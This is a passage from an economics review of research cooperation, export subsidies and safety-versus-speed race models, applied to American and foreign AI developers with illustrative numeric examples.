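Leahy and Neary say that cooperating firms "over-internalise" the spillover. Each firm considers its partner's lower costs, which are a real gain for the country, but also the sales that the partner will take from the partner's foreign rival. The government can already influence foreign sales through its export subsidy, so extra research for the same purpose is wasteful. The tax rises with *b* because a higher spillover makes each firm's research more useful against both foreign rivals.

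If the government sets the best taxes and subsidies, research and sales are the same whether or not the firms cooperate. Cooperation can improve on independent research only when policy is imperfect, and even then it may not. The two formulas imply that independent firms need a smaller correction than cooperating firms whenever the spillover is below 1.

This conclusion depends heavily on the export subsidy. If trade rules forbid it and all the buyers live abroad, the cooperating firms and the government both maximise combined home profit. The government would then intervene only to influence foreign research. With quantity competition and no leakage, it should subsidise the cooperating firms, for the same reason as in Spencer and Brander's model.

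They also expect many of their conclusions to reverse under price competition. Neary explains that a firm competing on price does too little research, because lower costs would lead it to cut its price and its rival would then cut its price too. In that case, a government that can also set export policy should subsidise research.

### When some of the leaked research comes back

In another version of the model, Leahy and Neary remove the spillover between the home firms and let research leak in both directions between each home firm and its foreign rival. Even a government that ignores foreign profits might not want to discourage research that leaks abroad. One reason is what they call the spillback effect. Home research lowers the foreign firm's costs, so the foreign firm sells more. Any further cost reduction then applies to more units, so the foreign firm does more research, and part of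 that research leaks back to the home firm.

Leaked research also directly harms the home country by helping the foreign firm take sales. In the linear model, this loss is always larger than the spillback if firms cannot use research to influence their rivals' sales, so the government should tax research.

If little research leaks to its rival, a home firm does too much research because it is trying to make the rival shrink. If more than half leaks, the firm does too little because it does not want to help the rival. The government may then have to encourage research because so much of it leaks.

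Leahy and Neary find that, for most values in their linear model with identical firms, the best subsidy rises as leakage increases. With the research cost from the earlier subsidy example, their formula gives a tax that falls from 0.33 with no leakage to 0.25 with half and 0.05 with complete leakage, on the same scale as before. If research cost half as much, the formula would give a subsidy of 0.13 with complete leakage.

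In AI, spillback would require a foreign developer to use American safety findings, do more research because of them and publish some of that research. Chinese developers that release their models and methods could plausibly do this.

### Applying the models to AI developers

In Leahy and Neary's model, home firms sell in different markets, so any domestic spillover helps the partner. American AI developers, however, sell to many of the same customers. When partners compete, a firm's research benefits its partner only if the spillover outweighs the sales the partner loses. In the three-firm model, this requires *b* to exceed (1 + *e*)/3. If *b* is below that level, cooperation reduces research.

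The tax on joint research depends on this difference too. Suppose *N* home firms sell the same product against one foreign rival, none of their research leaks abroad and the government can still use export policy. Leahy and Neary did not consider this case, but repeating their calculation for it shows that cooperating firms count 4/(*N* + 2) of the country's gain from lower costs. With one home firm this is 4/3, which produces the over-investment described above. With two it is 1, so the government should neither tax nor subsidise their research. With three it is 4/5, so cooperating firms do too little research and need a subsidy. The best export subsidy followed a similar pattern in the earlier example. There is therefore little reason to worry that several American developers facing one strong foreign rival would over-invest in research if they cooperated.

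Leahy and Neary also assume that cooperation does not change how much each firm learns from the other. AI developers that test each other's models cooperate to learn more, so the pooling example and DeCourcy's model are closer to what they do.

The models' focus on production costs matters less, because in the linear quantity model, research that makes customers willing to pay 0.2 more for a firm's product affects sales and profits in the same way as research that lowers its unit cost by 0.2. But safety research could have a larger spillover than most research on costs. If an accident at one developer makes customers distrust all of them, research that prevents the accident also protects competitors' sales, even if they never see the research.

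### Collusion and home buyers

Joint research can have some of the effects of collusion, even if the firms never discuss prices. The firms know that more research would lead them to sell more and push down the price, so they can keep the price up by agreeing to do less research. Neary therefore advises governments to be cautious about joint research unless the firms mainly export.

In the three-firm example with a domestic spillover of 0.2 and no leakage, joint budgeting raises the two home firms' combined profit by 0.02, while buyers lose 0.15. The firms would choose to cooperate, even though cooperation leaves their country worse off if the buyers live there.

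An increase in research would not be enough to reassure the government. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, two firms that jointly set both their research and their sales do the most research when the spillover is high, because they keep more of the benefit, but they also sell the least. In the closed-economy example above, research rises from 0.23 to 0.42 while the price rises from 7.73 to 8.12, and firms and consumers together are worse off than with no cooperation.

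In *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, Leahy and Neary find that when an industry has many firms, cooperation on research is always profitable for them. They conclude that governments probably don't need to encourage it, and their simulations suggest that weak enforcement of competition policy is harmful. Firms' eagerness to cooperate is therefore poor evidence that the public will benefit.

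This problem is more serious in AI than in the export-only models because American developers also sell to customers at home. Developers that share the results of safety tests can each improve their products while still competing for those customers. But if they agreed to limit spending on safety work that customers value, they could raise their profits at the customers' expense, even if they presented the agreement as cooperation on safety.

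## Subsidising against a foreign rival or cooperating with it

Cooperation among domestic developers excludes the foreign rival. A government could instead let its developer do research with the rival, or subsidise its developer to compete harder. *Beat 'em or Join 'em?* (Neary and O'Sullivan, 1999) compares the two policies in one model. One home firm and one foreign firm make the same product, compete in quantities and sell everything in a third country, so home welfare is the home firm's profit minus any subsidy. Each firm's research lowers its own unit cost and, through spillovers, lowers the other firm's by β times as much.

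### Who moves when

Neary and O'Sullivan solve four games, which differ in who chooses research and in when the government acts.

| Game | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | Each firm chooses its research | Each firm chooses its quantity | |
| Research cooperation | The firms choose research together | Each firm chooses its quantity | |
| Committed subsidy | The home government sets an export subsidy | Each firm chooses its research | Each firm chooses its quantity |
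| Uncommitted subsidy | Each firm chooses its research | The home government sets an export subsidy | Each firm chooses its quantity |

Cooperation here means only that the firms set their budgets jointly to maximise their combined profit. The spillover stays the same, and they still compete for customers. In the model, cooperating firms cannot receive subsidies, and the foreign government does nothing in any of the games.

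Under free trade, each firm has the strategic motives described earlier. With linear demand and identical firms, it does too much research if the spillover is below one half and too little if it is above. Cooperating firms also consider how their research affects each other's profits.

A committed subsidy shifts profit from the foreign firm, as in the basic subsidy models, but the government must now also weigh two other effects. The subsidy leads the home firm to do more research, which is wasteful if the firm was already doing too much. It also tends to discourage foreign research, some of which would have reached the home firm.

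In the fourth game, the government acts after the research is finished, so it considers only sales. In the linear model, its best subsidy per unit rises in proportion to the home firm's sales, and the firm knows this when it plans its research.

### Why cooperation helps at both ends

With linear demand and identical firms, the results depend only on β and on the effectiveness of research, η. Neary and O'Sullivan define η as θ²/(*b*γ), where θ is the fall in unit cost from one unit of research, *b* is how fast the price falls as sales rise, and γ is how fast research becomes more expensive. If we scale welfare so that each country gets 1 when research is useless, then:

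free trade: welfare = 9 × [9 − 2(2 − β)²η] / [9 − 2(1 + β)(2 − β)η]²

cooperation: welfare = 9 / [9 − 2(1 + β)²η]

The article prints both expressions without the leading 9, although its graphs use the scale on which welfare starts at 1.

The invented market from the earlier examples already has this scale, with a price of 10 minus total sales and a unit cost of 7. An effectiveness of 0.5 means that *x* units of research cost a firm *x*². The table shows what happens when the two firms move from free trade to cooperation.

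| Spillover | Research per firm | Price | Welfare per country | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 → 0.53 | 7.35 → 7.54 | 1.19 → 1.23 | 3.51 → 3.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 7.33 → 7.33 | 1.33 → 1.33 | 3.56 → 3.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 → 1.06 | 7.40 → 6.66 | 1.47 → 1.67 | 3.39 → 5.58 |

Both countries gain in the first and last rows, for opposite reasons. When the spillover is 0.3, each firm's research mostly takes sales from the other. Cooperation lets the firms agree to do less research, and buyers pay a higher price as a result. Neary and O'Sullivan describe cooperation in this case as an anti-competitive device, and the combined gain of firms and buyers falls. When the spillover is 0.9, a firm acting alone limits its research because most of what it finds will help its rival. Cooperation more than doubles research, and buyers gain more than the two firms do.

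The first case looks bad for a country with buyers of its own. At a spillover of 0.3, the home firm gains 0.04 from cooperation while buyers lose 0.48, so the home country is worse off if more than about 8% of that loss falls on home buyers.

Neary and O'Sullivan conclude that cooperation never lowers home profit, because it maximises the two firms' combined profit. That follows if the firms are identical, but if they differ, one can lose while the total rises. In the earlier case, the home firm publishes its results while its rival keeps its own secret, with spillovers of 0.8 to the rival and 0.2 to the home firm. Joint budgeting in the invented market then raises the rival's profit from 1.81 to 2.01 but lowers home profit slightly, from 0.759 to 0.753, so the home firm would agree only if the rival paid it something.

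### How the subsidy compares

The working-paper version of *Beat 'Em Or Join 'Em?* (Neary and O'Sullivan, 1998) gives the formulas for the two subsidy games. With an effectiveness of 0.5, these formulas imply the following levels of home welfare.

| Spillover | Free trade | Cooperation | Committed subsidy | Uncommitted subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 2.25 (rival driven out) | 2.25 (rival driven out) |
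| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.46 | −0.15 (rival driven out) |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.50 | −0.73 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.08 |

In the middle of the range, the committed subsidy does modestly better than cooperation. Cooperation does better only if research is effective and most of it spills over. At mid-range effectiveness, cooperation overtakes the committed subsidy at a spillover of about 0.82. Even with complete spillovers, it does so only if effectiveness is at least about 0.3.

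At a spillover of 0.3, the foreign rival's profit is 1.19 under free trade. It rises to 1.23 under cooperation and falls to 0.39 when the home government commits to its best subsidy.

The top row shows the largest gain. When research is effective and little of it leaks, the home government does best by setting a subsidy just high enough to drive the rival out. With no spillover, it pays 1.5 per unit. The home firm's research lowers its unit cost from 7 to 5.5, it supplies 3 units, and the price falls to 7, the rival's unit cost, so the rival produces nothing. Exclusion also removes the home firm's reason to over-invest, since no rival is left to deter. In this example, exclusion does better than ordinary rent shifting whenever the spillover is below about one quarter.

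Neary and O'Sullivan do not recommend exclusion, which they note would invite retaliation and the attention of international regulators. The exclusion scenario also seems to fit AI poorly, because a government that regards AI as strategically important can keep its developer in business even at a loss, and it is hard to drive a competitor out of a market once its models are free to download.

Retaliation makes the ordinary subsidy less valuable as well. If the foreign government commits to a subsidy at the same time, each country gets 0.71 at a spillover of 0.3, 0.96 at 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.9, by the same calculation. All three are below the free-trade figures, and therefore below cooperation. The case for the committed subsidy depends on the other government doing nothing, which is unlikely when its firm has just lost two thirds of its profit.

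### What if cooperation means sharing results?

Neary and O'Sullivan cite a survey in which the economist Zvi Griliches puts typical spillovers between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken at face value, this range favours the subsidy. But they add that firms can choose how much to tell each other, and Kamien and colleagues argued that cooperating firms would share everything.

If cooperation raises the spillover to 1, the home country and its foreign rival each get 1.80 in the invented market. A committed subsidy at a spillover of 0.3 gives the home country 1.46. Cooperation with full sharing is better for the home country than the committed subsidy unless the spillover would otherwise be below about 0.16, in which case excluding the rival gives the home country more. This comparison favours cooperation because it assumes that sharing is free and complete.

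### When the government cannot commit

A government may announce that it will subsidise exports by 0.75 per unit and no more. If, a year later, the home firm has done far more research than expected and its costs have fallen, a larger subsidy would shift more profit from the rival. If the government then raises the subsidy, and the firm foresaw that it would, the announcement had no effect.

At a spillover of 0.5, the home firm does 2.57 units of research in the uncommitted game, compared with 0.67 under free trade. The subsidy rises to 1.71 per unit. The firm earns 5.14, taxpayers pay 5.88, and the country is 0.73 worse off than if it had no industry. The foreign firm has a similar incentive to over-invest, because more foreign research tends to reduce the subsidy the home government chooses.

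At a spillover of 0.3, the home firm over-invests so much that the rival leaves the market. The firm then earns 7.14, but the subsidy costs taxpayers 7.29, so a government can lose overall even when it drives out the foreign competitor.

The home country does not always lose. With no spillover, an uncommitted subsidy gives it 1.125 when research is useless, nothing at an effectiveness of 0.25, and 2.25 at 0.5, where the benefit of excluding the rival covers the cost. A government would need to know its industry very well to rely on being at the favourable end of that range.

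Neary and O'Sullivan's remedy is a ceiling on subsidies. If the law capped the subsidy at 0.75 per unit in the example with a spillover of 0.5, the home firm could not raise it by doing extra research, and home welfare would return to 1.50. The ceiling would be politically hard to keep, because the home firm earns 3.00 with it and 5.14 without it, and so would lobby to have it lifted. Under cooperation the government pays nothing, so it does not have to commit to a ceiling.

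The commitment problem seems fairly serious for AI because developers decide on research and computing capacity years ahead, and one that has become important to national strategy is in a good position to ask for help afterwards.

### Subsidising or taxing the cooperation

Neary and O'Sullivan assume that governments leave cooperating firms alone. Qiu and Tao (1998), in *Policy on international R&D cooperation*, ask what each government would do if it could subsidise or tax its own firm's research within a cross-border agreement. They distinguish coordination, in which firms take account of each other's profits when setting their research budgets, from collaboration, in which they share results.

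Under coordination, each government should subsidise its own firm, and the best subsidy is larger when the firms coordinate more closely. The firms have agreed to hold back research that would hurt each other, and each government uses the subsidy to make its own firm hold back less. Under collaboration, the best policy may be a subsidy or a tax, but with linear demand it is never a tax.

Falvey and Teerasuwannajak (2012), in *Competitive and Harmonised R&D Policies for International R&D Alliances involving Asymmetric Firms*, reach the opposite conclusion about joint budgets. In their model, the foreign firm is better at research than the home firm, and partners that set budgets jointly also pool their profits and divide them by a fixed rule. They cite a study of 668 alliances from 1986 to 1992, in which up to half of those between firms of unequal size split profits equally.

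If the partners in a pooling arrangement split profits equally, the home firm receives only half the benefit of a subsidy that home taxpayers fund in full. With a tax, the home government keeps all the revenue while the foreign partner bears half the cost. Each government therefore taxes its own firm's research, whatever the spillover. It raises the tax until the partners cut research in its country so much that the extra revenue no longer makes up for the loss.

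When the firms in the invented market are identical, with an effectiveness and a spillover of 0.5 and an equal split, each country's welfare is 1.33 without taxes. If only the home government taxes research spending, its best rate is 25%, which raises home welfare to 1.35 and lowers foreign welfare to 1.29. If both governments do the same, research falls from 0.67 to 0.50 per firm and each country's welfare falls to 1.31. The loss is small in this example, but the governments are now competing with each other despite the cooperative agreement.

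The two papers reach different conclusions because they assume different profit-sharing terms in the firms' contract. A government should subsidise joint research if each firm keeps its own profit and tax it if the firms pool their profits, but the government may not see the contract.

The expected tax also affects which agreement firms choose. In Falvey and Teerasuwannajak's simulations, the firm that is worse at research always prefers to share results while keeping separate budgets, because it then gets its partner's knowledge and a subsidy from its own government. The better firm may prefer full cooperation if its partner is nearly as good, but may prefer no cooperation if its partner has little to contribute. These rankings come from a few chosen parameter values and an equal split of profits, so a different split could lead the two firms to prefer the same agreement.

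If the two governments set a common policy to maximise their combined welfare, they neither tax nor subsidise firms that set budgets jointly, because with all buyers abroad the firms already maximise the same total as the governments. Firms that only share results should get a subsidy to offset free-riding. The subsidy raises research to the level of full cooperation, and in the simulations both firms then prefer subsidised sharing.

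Kang (2000), in *Patent Infringement and Strategic Trade Policies*, reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Spencer and Brander found that two exporting governments acting together would tax research. In Kang's model, governments can also decide how far to protect research results. Acting together, they would remove the protection entirely and subsidise research to keep firms doing it.

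### Beyond one firm in each country

A government with several domestic developers can let them cooperate only with each other or with foreign developers as well. National cooperation gives domestic firms an advantage over foreign rivals, but in Motta's two-country model, both countries gain more when their firms form a single coalition than when each country allows only national cooperation.

Motta's result may not hold if firms compete on price. Carlson finds that international cooperation is then better than no cooperation but worse than letting only one country's firms cooperate.

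In *Strategic R&D policies spillovers and trade liberalisation*, by Le, Le Van and Vu, a government may do best to tax its firms' research if they sell only abroad, but should support it if they also sell at home. American developers do both, so the export-only models probably make restraining research look better for the United States than it is.

### A hazard that both countries share

The most important omission for AI is the risk of an accident that harms both countries. Judging by the models, adding this risk would not always strengthen the case for cooperating with the rival.

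Suppose the research makes AI systems safer as well as cheaper to run, and spills over equally in both respects. Each firm's safety then depends on its own research plus the share that reaches it from the other firm. In the invented market this total is:

| Spillover | Free trade, each firm | Cooperation, each firm | Committed subsidy, home firm | Committed subsidy, foreign firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
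| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 2.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

At a spillover of 0.3, cooperation makes both firms less safe than free trade does. The firms choose their budgets to maximise profit, and neither pays for the harm an accident would do to everyone else. The subsidy makes the home firm safer and the foreign firm less safe, so its effect on the home country depends on which firm is more likely to cause a disaster. At a spillover of 0.9, cooperation makes both firms much safer than free trade or the subsidy does.

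Sharing results matters more here than setting budgets jointly. If cooperation raises the spillover from 0.3 to 1, each firm's total rises to 2.40. A government worried about a shared hazard should therefore ask whether a proposed agreement makes the developers share what they learn, and be suspicious of one that only limits their spending.

All of this assumes that more research reduces danger. If research instead makes systems more capable and more dangerous, agreeing to do less of it when spillovers are low could protect both countries, and freely sharing results could put them at greater risk.

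## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

In the trade models, a firm that falls slightly behind its rival sells slightly less, whereas a developer that falls slightly behind in a race may lose a large prize altogether. Developers can also speed up by taking less care, and if a hurried developer causes a disaster, every country suffers. Each of these three features can reverse the earlier case for subsidising a domestic firm against a foreign rival.

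Suppose a home developer and a foreign rival compete for a prize worth 4. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined effort, and a unit of effort costs 1. Without subsidies, each puts in 1 unit and expects a net gain of 1. If a subsidy leads the home developer to put in 2 units, the rival cuts back only to 0.83, and home welfare falls to 0.83. The best subsidy in this case is zero. If the home developer starts out behind, a subsidy can lead the rival to put in more effort. When home effort rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the rival's best reply rises from 0.75 to 0.91. The export subsidy in the earlier example paid for itself only because the rival cut back.

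A rival can also respond without spending more, by moving staff and computing power from safety to speed. The home country then bears part of the added risk. If an accident by either developer would cause that country a loss of 25, raising the probability of an accident by half a percentage point cancels the 0.125 it gained from the earlier export subsidy.

### Capability, enmity and information

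Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built an early model of the trade-off between safety and speed in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, which measures how fast it could develop AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies.

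A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking pays if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader stops there:

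leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. If domestic developers pool their research and the lead grows to 0.3, the probability falls to 40%. If the results leak and the lead shrinks to 0.1, it rises to 80%. A rent-shifting subsidy therefore makes a disaster less likely when it goes to the leading developer, which gives that developer's country a reason to favour it that is absent from the trade models. For a country whose developer is behind, the same subsidy narrows the gap and makes a disaster more likely.

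Teams may also know only their own capability, or not know any team's capability. The table shows the probability of disaster in each case, calculated from the model's rules, with capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
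| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster, and so does knowing something about capabilities rather than nothing. A team that knows it is weak gives up most of its safety, and stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on how much capability matters. If capabilities range up to 4, with two teams and enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 8% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know both. Developers that test each other's AI models learn about each other's capability as well as about safety, and in this model of the race that knowledge may lower or raise the risk.

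### The number of developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm.

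If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed. This makes AGI arrive sooner and raises conditional doom risk, the probability of doom once somebody reaches AGI.

A much simpler race shows how this can happen. Each developer has equal resources, and its chance of arriving first is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, the probability of disaster equals the fraction of its resources it spent on speed. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth −1 to every developer. With *N* developers, each spends a fraction (*N* − 1)/(3*N* − 1) on speed.

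| Developers | Spent on speed | Probability of disaster | Expected payoff of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −0.14 |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though they expect a loss, whereas in smaller markets they expect to gain. In the simple race, the critical size is three. With four developers, each expects a loss of 0.09, but a developer that stopped while the others carried on would expect a loss of 0.27. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out, so it may as well try to win.

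The critical size also determines whether subsidies raise or lower conditional doom risk. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to Dziuda, they may also improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as capability, but they would raise the risk when there are many firms. She suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

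A firm may also gain by committing itself to caution. In the simple race with two developers, suppose one commits to spending only 10% on speed. The other's best reply is to cut its own spending on speed from 20% to about 15%, and the probability of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The committed developer's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38. But the commitment has to be credible, because once the rival has slowed down, the first developer would do better by returning to 18%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can also improve welfare in some environments, and the Harris article explains that such a project may encourage private competitors to be more careful.

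Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why developers race. They compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on research computing would extend this to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4%.

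Those figures depend on assumptions about speed and danger that Gan presents as illustrative. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. If the contest accounts for most of the gap, making developers pay for the harm they cause would leave much of the race in place. Tan puts more weight on liability in *The Suicide Region* (2025), arguing that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin.

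### If only the domestic developers consolidate

A government can arrange a merger among its own developers much more easily than one that includes a foreign rival. The effects of such a merger are inferred here from the simple race model, not from the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Suppose two home developers and one foreign rival each hold a third of the resources, and the home developers merge. The merged firm still loses 1 in a disaster.

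| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Home spending on speed | 25% | 17% |
| Foreign spending on speed | 25% | 22% |
| Home developer wins safely | 50% | 50% |
| Foreign developer wins safely | 25% | 31% |
| Disaster | 25% | 19% |

The merger lowers the home country's risk of disaster and leaves its chance of a safe victory unchanged. The foreign rival also faces a lower risk, and it wins more often because the merged firm no longer has a domestic competitor to outrun. Domestic consolidation therefore helps the rival in this example, whereas in the trade models a government would judge the merger by how much profit it took from the rival.

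The rival slows down only a little. Gan finds a similar effect when one developer adopts the cautious pace alone. Its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. The result of the merger also depends on the merged firm putting more of its resources into safety. If its government wants it to win whatever the risk, the merger could give it more resources for speed.

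Research cooperation affects the race less than a merger does. Two developers that share safety results but set their own release dates are still racing. To get the benefit shown in the table, they would also have to agree on how fast to go, which is much closer to what competition law forbids.

### Cheaper computing and help for one developer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when a government or a cloud provider makes computing cheaper. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster costs every developer something. The two outputs are:

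performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding it. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the output of each grows with computing. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

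If both kinds of computing double, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if it is above. A general computing subsidy can therefore raise the risk even if developers use some of it for safety.

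The effect of helping only one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. When capable systems are hard to make safe, a small subsidy tends to raise the risk of disaster. A very large one brings that risk close to zero, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can be careful without falling behind. Driving out the rival, which Neary and O'Sullivan found could be profitable, would therefore also be safe. But Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize has a fixed value, and the result would not strictly hold if a developer also valued better or earlier AI for its own sake. The rival may also survive with its own government's help, which would leave the home country paying for a subsidy in the middle range, where it raises the risk.

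The effect of a moderate subsidy depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and halve the price of computing for one or both. If greater capability makes safety moderately harder, the best policy is to subsidize the stronger developer. This widens its lead and somewhat reduces the pressure to trade safety for speed, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If capability makes safety very much harder, the best policy is no subsidy.

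If there is little conflict between capability and safety, helping the stronger developer can backfire because the weaker one cuts corners on safety to keep up. When any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race, helping the weaker developer therefore improves safety more. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better under most assumptions about θ.

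Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy to the more careful developer reliably improves safety only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does, and only if the danger comes from the winner alone. When the difference is small, the subsidy often makes things worse, because the less careful developer responds by cutting safety further. If the careful developer instead differs in expecting a disaster to be worse, it is often better to subsidise its competitor, because the competitor has less reason to hurry once it is ahead and the careful developer will not give up as much safety to keep up.

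Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they tested each claim by computer for many combinations of values. Their results are therefore less certain than theorems. The subsidy in their model applies to all computing. A contract that gives a developer cheaper computing in return for a set level of safety might avoid the problem, but they leave this to future work.

### When safer technology leads to riskier choices

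Even when safety research works, it can lead developers to take risks they had avoided. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a cautious version, or deploy a more capable version that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a shared disaster. When research makes the capable version safer, a state that had avoided it may start to use it, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation.

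In a hypothetical example, a state that is behind can deploy a cautious version, with a 40% chance of winning and a 5% risk of disaster, or a bold version, with an 80% chance of winning and a 20% risk. It values victory at 1 and disaster at −5. The cautious version is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and the bold one 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the state chooses the cautious one. If the leader then publishes a technique that halves the bold version's risk, that version is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The state switches to it, and the risk of disaster doubles from 5% to 10%. The technique would have to cut the bold version's risk below 5% to make anyone safer.

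If victory is worth 3, the laggard chooses the bold version even at a 20% risk, so the same technique halves the danger. Stafford and colleagues conclude more generally that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because a bitter rival that is already taking the worst risks has less room to respond by taking more. This casts some doubt on the intuition that a country should share safety methods with its friends first.

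They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In their model, if enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners, the risk is lower while the laggard stays behind. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the risk falls when the laggard catches up. A capable laggard may gamble because it expects to lose otherwise, while a state that has caught up can wait and learn. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and cannot wait. American and Chinese developers can wait, so it seems unsafe to assume that a larger American lead always lowers the risk.

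### The value of open sharing

In the earlier pooling example, each of the two home developers earned 1.44 if the foreign rival learned nothing and 1.21 if it learned everything. Moving from domestic pooling to open sharing therefore costs the home country 0.46 when all the buyers live abroad.

The following extension adds accidents. It does not come from a published model, and its accident figures are invented. If the shared results also make the rival's systems safer, then:

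home gain from open sharing = (fall in accident probability × home loss from an accident) − 0.46

If an accident would cost the home country 20, open sharing benefits the country if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than 2.3 percentage points. If all the buyers live at home, the cost of sharing drops from 0.46 to about 0.14, and a fall of 0.7 points is enough. Home developers would not lose these sales by sharing a technique that made systems safer but no cheaper or more attractive.

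However, the rival may use the shared results to go faster. Suppose it has a 10% probability of causing an accident, and the results would cut this to 5% if it kept to its present speed. The table shows the home country's gain when the buyers live abroad.

| What the rival does | Accident probability | Home gain from open sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present speed | 5% | 0.54 |
| Uses half the safety gain to go faster | 7.5% | 0.04 |
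| Uses all of it to go faster | 10% | −0.46 |
| Goes faster still, as in risk compensation | 12% | −0.86 |

Sharing benefits the home country as long as the rival gives up less than 54% of the safety gain. A faster rival may also win a prize that the home country would otherwise have won. If that prize is worth 10 to the home country and the rival's chance of taking it rises by 5 percentage points, the home country loses another 0.5, and the second row becomes a loss. The home developers might then hurry too, which would raise their accident probability.

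Openness looks much better in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move everyone closer to danger. Developers would then slow down to the pace they would choose together. This result requires complete and immediate publication. Real developers publish late and keep some results private, so a rival that catches up still has a chance to pull ahead. Partial leakage can make a race closer while still leaving developers a reason to race, and this describes the present exchange between American and Chinese developers better than Gan's ideal case does.

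A leader could instead share results on condition that the rival stays out of the most dangerous part of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, another draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the rival gives up one kind of technology. This resembles the exchange of civilian nuclear technology for promises not to build nuclear weapons.

Paying the laggard not to race may not work. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat, and the laggard can foresee this. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. When both everyday advances and the final prize are valuable, a deal requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small. A laggard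 that is too far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring.

### When competition raises safety spending

Competition does not necessarily reduce safety when accidents mainly hurt the firm that causes them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several firms that buy access to it. A buyer might be a travel agency that uses a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the buyers can spend money on further safety training.

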